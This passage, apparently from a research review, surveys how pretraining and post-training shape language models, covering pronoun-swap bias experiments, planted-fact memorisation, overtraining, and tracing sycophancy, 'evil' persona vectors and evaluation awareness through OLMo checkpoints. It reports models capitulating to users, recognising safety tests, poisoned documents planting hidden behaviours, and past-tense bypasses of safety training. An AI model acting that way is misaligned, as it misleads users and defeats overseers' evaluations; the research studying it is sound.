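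Experiments that change training have shown that altering the training text late in training can change a model's scores on bias tests, and that later learning can depend on a particular internal structure. They provide less evidence about the effects of model size, because most cover only one or two sizes.

### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues tested whether the gender of pronouns in the training text affects gender bias. They took four models trained on deduplicated text, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, which was 7 per cent of the run, or about 10,000 steps. They started from the saved checkpoints and optimizer states and used the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran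 a longer version that covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 per cent.

Two tests measured bias. WinoBias uses sentences about people in various jobs, and its score is the share of questions on which the model gives a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of similar sentences, and its score is the share of pairs in which the model has lower perplexity on the more stereotyped sentence. On both tests, 50 per cent means no overall preference.

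The swap lowered the WinoBias score at every size. The 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which started with higher scores. Performance on LAMBADA, the last-word test, hardly changed.

This comparison is good causal evidence, because the two runs at each size differ only in the pronouns in their training data. The change also took surprisingly little training. By the last 7 per cent of a Pythia run, the learning rate has fallen to about 11 per cent of its peak, and the deduplicated models were on their second pass through the data, so they had already trained on the same text with its original pronouns.

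The experiment tested a change in how common the pronouns are, which isn't the same as making the text fair. Suppose a test has 50 questions about stereotypically male jobs and 50 about stereotypically female ones, and a model picks the stereotyped pronoun on 65 of the 100. If the swap causes the model to answer "she" every time, it will pick the stereotyped pronoun on 50, which is a perfect score even though the model is now biased toward "she".

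The two explanations that Biderman and colleagues offer for the effect of size are also hard to combine. They suggest that larger models are less stereotyped on WinoBias because these models can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, where larger models are more stereotyped, they suggest that greater capacity makes models learn biases more strongly. Since greater capacity is used to explain both results, it doesn't help much in predicting whether the next model size will be more or less biased.

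The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the team did not determine whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable. The large differences between PolyPythias seeds on tests of gender bias make unreliability more likely. Neither test was designed for models that predict the next token, so the team had to adapt both.

### Planted facts and sequences

Researchers who study memorisation in a released model can't control how often a passage occurred in its training text, and they may overlook near-copies. They can avoid both problems by inserting text that exists nowhere else into a model's training data.

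In 2024, Chang and colleagues trained a model on passages containing invented facts. The model's probability for a fact rose each time it trained on the passage, then fell as it trained on other text. What a model retains therefore depends on how much it forgets between copies of a passage. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy adds 1 to the log-probability of a fact and the model keeps a fixed fraction of its accumulated gain until the next copy.

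| Fraction kept until the next copy | Gain after 1 copy | After 3 copies | After 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If copies of a passage are far apart in the training text, ten lead to hardly more memorisation than one. This would explain why diluting a passage in more text reduces memorisation. In experiments with the Hubble models, whose developers planted passages in the training text, the same number of copies led to less memorisation in a larger corpus. The models also tended to forget passages that appeared only early in training. This experimental result supports the order effect that Lesci and colleagues had inferred from Pythia.

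In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Huang and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a model are responsible for reciting a planted sequence. They used a method called cross-model interchange to move internal activations between a model that had memorised the sequence and one that had not. In over half of the cases where this produced the memorised token, the result depended only on components for general language modelling.

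If a finished model recites a passage using the same parts that it uses to write ordinary English, disabling those parts to remove the passage will damage its English too. Biderman and colleagues offer this as the reason why attempts at such "unlearning" often make models worse in general.

Duan and colleagues found that attacks meant to detect whether a given passage was in Pythia's training data barely beat random guessing. Kuditipudi and colleagues did detect a model's training order, using a test that pooled evidence from many passages. Both results can be true, because most passages could leave a faint trace without being at risk of recitation.

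### Delaying syntactic attention

Researchers can plant text in the training data to test the effect of data. They can also stop a structure from forming inside the network to see whether later learning depends on it.

Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on masked language models, which fill in missing words and can look at the text on both sides of a gap. During training, some attention heads in these models suddenly begin to connect words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. The models get better at grammar soon afterwards. To test whether the two events are linked, the team added a term to the training loss:

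total loss = prediction loss + λ × amount of syntactic attention

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The researchers could change λ partway through a run to suppress syntactic attention for a while and then let it develop.

Models that could not form syntactic attention did not develop normal grammatical abilities. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues treat this as confirmation that syntactic attention leads to the later improvement. More surprisingly, suppressing syntactic attention briefly and then allowing it produced a better model than uninterrupted training, which suggests that it competes with something else useful early in training.

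The penalty could have harmed grammar in other ways, since it restricts what attention heads can do in general. Penalising an unrelated attention pattern equally strongly would help rule this out. The result also may not apply to models such as Pythia, which can attend only to earlier words.

Changing the training data is a gentler way to influence structure. Biderman and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues (2024), who trained models on text of varying grammatical complexity. The mix of simple and complex sentences determined whether a model learned a rule based on sentence structure or a shortcut based on word order. In the repeated runs of the question-forming task, the seed alone could decide which one a model learned, so the data probably changes the odds of each outcome without guaranteeing either.

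### Skills that appear only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a checkpoint is another way to intervene, and it can reveal learning that ordinary tests miss. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: summarising news, writing questions, recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 6,000 training examples. They also trained the checkpoints to follow instructions, and tested all the models with four worked examples in the prompt.

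The tests fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the base model improved early in pretraining and stopped improving after about step 342,000. Fine-tuning did not help on these tests, even at checkpoints where the model was still doing badly. On others, including the sentence-inference test MNLI, the base model did not improve during pretraining, but fine-tuning helped a lot at every checkpoint.

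For this second group, later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning, although the base models' scores had not changed. The base models had therefore learned something useful for the task during pretraining but could not use it when prompted. A flat curve for a base model is weak evidence that it has stopped learning, and a skill can appear in prompted tests much later than the underlying knowledge forms. Sun and Dredze also cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that scores after fine-tuning can help predict when a skill will emerge without fine-tuning.

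Sun and Dredze are inconsistent about how the benefit of fine-tuning changes over pretraining. They report that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning than later ones, but also that the benefit grew until about step 424,000. Both claims could be true of different datasets. They conclude that developers with little money could stop pretraining early and fine-tune instead, though they found no way to identify when to stop without fine-tuning many checkpoints.

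Fine-tuning also caused the models to lose some of their existing abilities. Models fine-tuned on a classification task lost an average of 61.4 per cent of their score on tasks that require writing text. When models were fine-tuned on a writing task instead, their classification scores changed by an average of only 0.3 per cent. This difference is less meaningful than it looks, because the base models scored at chance on the classification tasks and had little ability to lose.

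The experiment took all its intermediate checkpoints from one 1B model and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds. It also fine-tuned each checkpoint for the same number of passes through the examples, so an early checkpoint might have caught up with later ones if given more passes.

### Can pretraining last too long?

Longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of example conversations, with the best learning rate chosen for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on science questions.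 Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" calls this effect catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only a few points. The effect depended on what was measured. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its performance on that task but also made it lose more of its older abilities.

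*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* attributes this difficulty to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the parameters does more damage after longer pretraining. To test this explanation, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. With enough noise, perplexity first improved with longer pretraining and then got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

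A simple network shows how this can happen. Springer and colleagues analysed a network of two linear layers that learns a set of features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. A feature of strength σ contributes σ² to the loss until the network learns it. Once the network has learned it, noise in one layer passes through the feature in the other layer and adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature therefore changes the loss after noise by

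2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

This is negative for strong features and positive for any feature weaker than 2dγ². For example, take four features with strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and let 2dγ² be 3. The table leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
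| 3 | 1 | 51 | 52 |
| 4 | 0 | 54 | 54 |

The network improves with every feature it learns, but once noise is added, it performs best with only two. The weaker features help less than the added vulnerability to noise hurts. With less noise, the decline would start later or not at all, which fits the finding that gentler fine-tuning can delay it. But gentle fine-tuning may also leave the model worse at the new task.

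Model size affects this decline, though the evidence is limited. Under the same conditions, Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, or these models may not have been trained for long enough. In OLMo-1B, the decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7B model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. No evidence yet shows that this ratio determines when the decline begins, but models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens are clearly not overtrained to the same degree.

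Qi and colleagues partly check this with models that completed their learning-rate schedules. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their 1B models, which all had the same mid-training on mathematics. The first figure in each cell was measured after fine-tuning, and the second after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The tests outside mathematics cover code, logic, tables and common sense.

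| Pretraining tokens | Mathematics, one answer | Other tests, majority of 16 answers | Other tests, at least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.1 / 18.0 | 24.6 / 31.0 | 55.7 / 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 12.8 / 17.5 | 25.6 / 31.6 | 55.3 / 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 14.1 / 20.1 | 24.8 / 29.9 | 54.4 / 62.6 |

When Qi and colleagues doubled the pretraining text from 160 to 320 billion tokens, mathematics scores still improved, but the other scores fell by between 0.8 and 2.3 points. They see this as consistent with overtraining. Declines this small would need repeated runs to confirm, and the longest run had only about 320 tokens per parameter, far below the point where OLMo-1B began to decline. The results are stronger evidence that the benefit of more pretraining levels off than that it reverses.

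### The learning rate as a possible cause

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more text and at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate explains much of the damage.

Their argument is based on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward in its steepest direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is (s/2)x², where s is the sharpness and x the distance from the minimum. The gradient is sx, so one step with learning rate η moves the model from x to

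x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If s is greater than 2/η, the model jumps over the minimum and lands further away than it started, so training can settle only where s is below about 2/η. When the learning rate η falls by a factor of ten, this limit rises by a factor of ten, and the model can move into much sharper regions. Fine-tuning then moves it within a region where small movements have large effects. This account is exact for plain gradient descent on a simple loss. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved these optimizers behave the same way.

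Researchers estimated sharpness by adding noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. The most useful results come from Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as the models trained on more text, and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning also began to cause much more forgetting once the rate fell.

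This is good evidence that the amount of text is not the only cause. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the learning rate is the cause. Developers often also change the mix of training text in the final phase, which could affect how a model responds to fine-tuning.

The learning rate alone does not easily explain the results from the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch. The rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained for longer were still more fragile. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the schedule may have contributed, but the length of training seems to matter as well.

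The results also seem to contradict an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that checkpoints with a high learning rate did worse after fine-tuning than finished models. However, Qi and colleagues tested how well a model did on the kind of problem it was fine-tuned for, while Rofin and colleagues tested how much of its other ability it lost. Lowering the learning rate before fine-tuning could plausibly help a model do better on those problems but also make it lose more of its other ability.

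Rofin and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning learning rate in four 1B models. Among models that fitted the new examples equally well, those fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more general ability. They recommend the lowest rate at which the model still learns the task. Other researchers they cite suggest keeping the pretraining rate higher, shortening the period in which it falls or not lowering it at all. The five K2-Horizon runs with a constant rate could help test the last idea on larger models.

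Stronger weight decay during pretraining may also make a model easier to fine-tune. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine versions of a 1B OLMo 2 model, pretrained with three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates, after fine-tuning each on six sets of worked reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning. The model that was best before fine-tuning was not always best afterwards, so a developer who chooses a pretraining recipe by its loss could miss the one that gives the best fine-tuned model.

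### Choosing the training text

These experiments suggest several ways for a developer to control what a model learns. The most direct is to leave out text that would teach it something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data and found that the resulting models were hard to teach that knowledge through further training, while their other abilities were largely intact. Filtering before training avoids the difficulty that Huang and colleagues found with removing memorised text afterwards. But it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt.

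If a few documents are enough to do harm, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them. Researchers reported in 2025 that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a hidden harmful behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. A developer therefore can't count on a larger corpus to dilute the planted documents' effect, although dilution does reduce memorisation of ordinary passages. One possible reason is that the behaviour depends on a trigger phrase that seldom appears in other training text, so training on that text seldom overwrites the behaviour.

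Developers can also choose when a model trains on certain text. The pronoun swap shows that data from the last 7 per cent of training can have a visible effect, but the experiment didn't test whether the effect would survive fine-tuning, which also matters for deciding when to add examples of safe behaviour. An experiment could test this by putting the same examples at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, giving every model the same post-training and then comparing them. Comparing only the base models would favour late placement, because the effect of recent text has had less time to fade.

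Some evidence suggests that the final checkpoint may not be the best one to fine-tune. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues cite Masud and colleagues (2024), who found that early checkpoints of RoBERTa, another model that fills in missing words, were the best ones to fine-tune for detecting hate speech. *Position* also cites evidence that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning. The RoBERTa result may not apply to safety training, because detecting hate speech is a different skill from refusing to produce it.

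Mixing in old text is a way to limit forgetting when the training data changes. Qi and colleagues mid-trained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and replaced some of the mathematics with general text like that used in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model and tested it on school-level word problems.

| General text | Mathematical text | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
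| no mid-training | no mid-training | 6.04% |
| 0 | 50 billion | 19.27% |
| 1.6 billion | 48.4 billion | 16.21% |
| 8 billion | 42 billion | 21.01% |
| 16 billion | 34 billion | 15.22% |

Mid-training clearly helped, and including general text reduced the loss of older abilities. The best proportion of general text is much less certain. Qi and colleagues recommend about 5 per cent, but that figure compares 8 billion tokens of general text with the 160 billion tokens of pretraining. The same 8 billion tokens make up 16 per cent of the mid-training text. Scores also fall, rise and fall again as the share of general text increases, which looks more like variation between runs than a real optimum.

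When developers find a behaviour they don't want, they may try to trace it back to particular documents. Biderman and colleagues point out that this can mean measuring either a document's average effect across training runs with reshuffled data or its effect in the actual run. A document from the last day of training may have had a large effect on the released model because it came last, but a small effect on average. Removing it and training again would then change little if similar text took its place at the end.

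### Repairing models or understanding training

Most developers deal with unwanted behaviour after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model or filtering its inputs and outputs. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues compare this to film crews leaving mistakes to be fixed in post-production. Their main evidence is that these fixes are fragile. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and users can bypass it by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

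The paper also gives examples from outside language models. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the images more varied without changing the model. Google Photos once labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. After years of failed attempts to correct this, Google stopped it from recognising primates at all.

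Biderman and colleagues want researchers to aim for three abilities, each harder than the one before. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it starts. Intervention means noticing that a training run is heading toward an undesirable result and changing its course. Design means choosing a model's properties in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

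By this standard, progress is uneven. Researchers can predict loss well, but they still can't reliably forecast which passages a large model will memorise. The pronoun swap shows that they can intervene in training, but they planned that change beforehand rather than in response to a warning sign during the run. Designing a model to meet a chosen target is further off. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate reported in official employment statistics. Matching the training data to those rates doesn't achieve this, and no known method does.

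They add that success at these tasks alone would not be enough, because someone could fit a curve to past runs, or try thousands of recipes until one worked, without knowing why. They regard the three abilities as signs of understanding, and their goal is a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour it does.

Biderman and colleagues discuss four views that oppose theirs. The first is that engineering is sufficient, because large experiments, benchmarks and repairs have produced enormous progress without much theory. They accept this success but reply that a method that works at one model size may fail at the next, and that nobody can predict which methods will. The decline of small Pythia models late in training is a modest example, since it may come from an architectural choice that doesn't cause this problem in larger models.

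Others doubt that a useful theory is possible, because neural networks are too complicated and training involves too much chance. Proponents reply that a theory can be approximate. Genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and loss curves are already predictable. The repeated runs discussed earlier support both sides to some extent. Average accuracy was similar across seeds but individual answers varied, so a theory might be able to predict average accuracy but never individual answers.

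A newer view is that AI systems should do the research. They could propose hypotheses, run experiments and find patterns too complex for people to follow. On this view, if the resulting models are reliably better, it may not matter whether anyone understands why. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses improving a model with understanding it. If people can't understand the research any better than the model, it doesn't help them anticipate failures. The objection is stronger for safety than for performance, because a benchmark can confirm that a model has improved, but testing can't cover every situation in which it might do harm.

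The last view, from people who work on safety, is that waiting for a theory of training would leave users unprotected, because companies are releasing models now and post-training can already reduce harm. Biderman and colleagues call this concern legitimate and agree that short-term measures are often necessary. But they argue that many safety failures keep coming back because developers treat the symptoms, and that methods such as data filtering could supplement existing safeguards. Cost is a serious obstacle, because properly testing a new pretraining filter means training another model from the start, while developers can test a new round of fine-tuning on an existing model.

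## Evidence from traits traced through to the released model

A released assistant may flatter its users, take on a hostile character or behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers can use checkpoints from every stage of training to see whether such traits come from pretraining or from later stages, and so where they might intervene. Studies of OLMo 3 and a few other open model families find some form of each trait before post-training. But post-training mostly determines which questions make an assistant give in to a user, so two assistants built from the same base model can give in on quite different questions.

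### Planting an answer and pushing against it

Sycophancy means changing an answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. To follow it through training, Huang and Cai gave their 741 checkpoints the same short conversations about moral questions. In one, the user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first answer, such as "wrong", and the user replies. The researchers then record how the model divides its probability between "wrong" and "acceptable" for its second verdict.

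The user's reply can be an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), a bare challenge ("Are you sure?") or a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The neutral remark is needed because models also change their verdicts without pressure. OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict without pressure 46 per cent of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage.

Planting the first answer gives every checkpoint the same position to defend. Each question runs twice, once with each verdict planted, so a general preference for one of the words largely cancels out. The drawback is that the model never chose the answer, and abandoning a wrong verdict counts the same as abandoning a right one. Whether the answer is planted matters for bare challenges. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study that tested whether models gave up their own correct answers when challenged, and found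 this behavior largely absent from base models but present after post-training.

Suppose a model gives "wrong" the following probabilities as its second verdict on the peanut story.

| User's reply | First answer "wrong" | First answer "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| "This was wrong" | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Neutral remark | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| "This was acceptable" | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons the planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. The chance of switching rises from 0.10 to 0.60 when the planted verdict is "wrong" and from 0.25 to 0.75 when it is "acceptable". Both increases are 0.50, so capitulation is 0.50.

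Deference is how far the second verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever verdict came first:

deference = ½ × average of [P("wrong" | user says wrong) − P("wrong" | user says acceptable)]

The two differences are 0.55 and 0.65, so deference is 0.30. Because of the factor of a half, its maximum is 0.5.

### When models start giving in

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data for OLMo 3 7B. Within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, the model's average capitulation over 240 moral questions rose from 0.24 to 0.59, and deference rose from 0.21 to 0.43, close to its maximum. Capitulation to bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later, from −0.03 to 0.17.

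The published figures imply that about 40 per cent of the rise in capitulation came from a lower chance of switching after the neutral remark. By these figures, that chance fell from 0.46 to about 0.32, while the chance of switching after an opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91.

When the user stated an opinion along with the question, rather than after the assistant's answer, the model's deference was already 0.33 before mid-training and hardly changed when mid-training began. So the new data probably taught the model less about agreeing with people than about how to behave in a conversation after it has answered. This is an inference, because the mid-training mix also contained more mathematics and code, and no run left out the instructions.

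Other families developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first measured checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Apertus 8B's capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, although its training text included instruction-like sources. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers. So instruction-like text doesn't always have the effect it seems to have had in OLMo 3.

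Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In most of the training histories that Huang and Cai studied, models already capitulated before preference optimisation. Post-training changed capitulation by a median of 0.11, up in some models and down in others. Of the two main versions of OLMo 3 7B, Instruct became less likely to give in, while Think, which was trained to reason at length, became more likely to.

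### Which questions a model gives in on

Two models that give in to pressure at the same average rate can do so on different questions. Huang and Cai call a model's question-by-question responses to pressure its item map. They used earlier checkpoints and related models to predict each released model's item map.

Part of any map reflects questions on which a model is unsure anyway. The researchers therefore first predicted the released model's map from the way the other checkpoint answered without pressure. They then added that checkpoint's own map and measured how much the prediction error fell on questions they had not used to fit the prediction:

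gain = 1 − (squared error with the map / squared error without it)

If the error falls from 100 to 15, the gain is 0.85. A gain of 0 means the checkpoint's responses to pressure add nothing. The table gives the gains for moral questions when the user states an opposing opinion. A sibling is another assistant trained from the same base model.

| Released model | Base model | Own fine-tuning checkpoint | Own preference checkpoint | Best sibling |
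|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The high gains from the preference checkpoints are expected, because only a stage of reinforcement learning separates them from the released models. The fine-tuning checkpoints are a stronger test because they come a stage earlier, and they still predict much more than any sibling does. This is true even for the OLMo 3 siblings, which share some post-training because the Instruct models start from a fine-tuned Think checkpoint.

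Tülu 3 8B, Hermes 3 8B and Meta's Instruct model all started from Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of switching from 0.12 to 0.94, but the Instruct model's only from 0.49 to 0.60. Huang and Cai chose this story because the models differed so much on it, so it is an extreme case.

The item map was also unstable during most of pretraining. In the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 families, using one checkpoint's map to predict the next checkpoint's map typically gave a gain of only 0.01 to 0.13. K2-Horizon's map was more stable during mid-training, with typical gains of 0.60 for the 3.7B model and 0.43 for the 7B, but it still predicted little about the released models.

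Five experimental versions of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or preference optimisation. The base model's map gave gains of 0.33 to 0.94 for these versions across all types of pressure. This suggests that fine-tuning and preference optimisation rewrite the map, and that reinforcement learning alone may leave much of it in place. This is not a general rule, however, because the gains fell to between 0.05 and 0.76 when the researchers used the models' normal chat format instead of plain speaker labels, and OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its final map during reinforcement learning.

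### What this means for an audit

An auditor can't rely on tests of an assistant's base model, or of a sibling assistant built from the same base, to find where the assistant is most likely to give in to pressure. Huang and Cai took the 48 of 240 questions on which pressure changed Tülu 3 70B's answers most, and tried to identify them using other models. The list from its own preference checkpoint was 90 per cent correct (about 43 questions) and the list from a sibling was 50 per cent correct, while a random list would be about 20 per cent correct. A sibling might do even worse for most other assistants, because Tülu 3 70B had the highest sibling gain in the table.

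An auditor with full access to the released model could test it on all 240 questions. The preference checkpoint is more useful when testing is expensive, or when a developer wants to prepare tests before the last stage of training ends. Outside auditors can use this method only if the developer shares the checkpoint. The test covered only short English conversations with two possible answers, so it doesn't show how often the assistant would give in during ordinary use.

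### Persona vectors

Researchers can also trace a trait inside a model using a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, and repeated the work on Apertus 8B.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers gave them a story to continue. One prompt describes a character called Alex who wants to cause harm and has just found a neighbour's lost wallet. A matching prompt describes a harmless Alex. Another language model scores each continuation for coherence and for the trait, and the researchers discard those that fail on either. They average the model's activations over the remaining text for each version of Alex and subtract:

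v = (average for evil Alex) − (average for harmless Alex)

To test the vector, they add it to the activations at one layer while the model writes about a neutral situation:

h → h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push relative to them. This scaling makes the pushes comparable between checkpoints, since activations change in length during training. The vector works if the new text expresses more of the trait.

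Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They might exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished OLMo 3 Instruct model, though later ones worked better. Vectors from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions. This is low, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0. Preference optimisation did most to weaken the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors.

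A steering vector can count as working even if its effect is modest. In one test of the evil vector, steering raised the average evil score by 11 points, from 1.5 out of 100. The scores varied widely, so steering probably changed some answers a lot and many others hardly at all.

The results for Apertus were similar. Its first public checkpoint, after 1.4 per cent of pretraining, already had working vectors. The one important exception was that evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

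*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that pretraining creates these traits and post-training only adjusts their strength, which would make pretraining the natural place to intervene. The early vectors are good evidence that pretraining creates usable directions, but weaker evidence about the assistant's normal behaviour, because researchers can change what a model writes by pushing along a direction it rarely uses on its own. No experiment in the study tested whether preventing an early direction from forming during training would produce a safer assistant.

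### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) studied how often models mention in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. They gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 the same 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and had another language model look for such remarks.

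The remarks were rare in pretraining, occurring in only about 1.2 per cent of properly formatted chains of reasoning even at the last checkpoint tested. They became much more common with fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference optimisation and increased again during reinforcement learning. Over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning in the 32B Think model, the rate grew about 1.5-fold on average, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the most realistic of the five sets of requests. The pretraining tests stopped at step 656,000, before mid-training introduced worked reasoning, so they don't rule out an increase during mid-training.

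The first increase may simply come from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning and preference data shared 6,735 safety prompts, and 21 per cent of the fine-tuning example answers to these prompts mentioned a possible test, so the model had many such remarks to imitate.

The drop during preference optimisation is harder to explain. Among the preference pairs, 8 per cent of the better answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6 per cent of the worse ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the remarks became rarer because 8 per cent is still less than 21. But preference optimisation doesn't simply imitate the better answers. Its usual loss is

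loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on this loss favours whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, so the difference between 8 and 1.6 per cent should, on its own, make the remarks more common. But the answers also differ in many other ways, and learning one of those differences may have reduced the remarks as a side effect.

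In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured both the remarks and an internal direction at four stages of OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They found the direction by comparing activations on 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then used it to separate ordinary conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

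The direction could already separate benchmark questions from real conversations in the base models, and it did so better after fine-tuning. The direction then hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the later stages. This is some evidence of an early internal distinction, but the two kinds of text also differ in topic and style, which the direction may partly detect. In several layers of the OLMo models, it did worse than chance.

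The models put the distinction into words much less often. For MASK questions, the table gives the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Released Think model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Both studies found an increase with fine-tuning, but Heidari's team saw no drop at the preference stage in the 32B model, where Bharadwaj and Kirk saw a sharp one. The prompts may explain the difference, since one study used questions about honesty and the other used harmful requests. In addition, almost all the signs in Heidari's study were weak or ambiguous, and its judge gave the lower score in unclear cases.

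Within each model, the internal direction was a poor predictor of which prompts would lead to a remark. For most models, the correlation was no stronger than with a random direction. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side still increased the remarks, by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in the 7B Think model.

It is less clear whether the remarks lead to better behaviour in tests. Some requests tend to produce both remarks and refusals, so Bharadwaj and Kirk compared attempts at the same request with and without a remark. Reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the link between remarks and refusals, but the results varied a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

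### How an early direction and a late pattern can coexist

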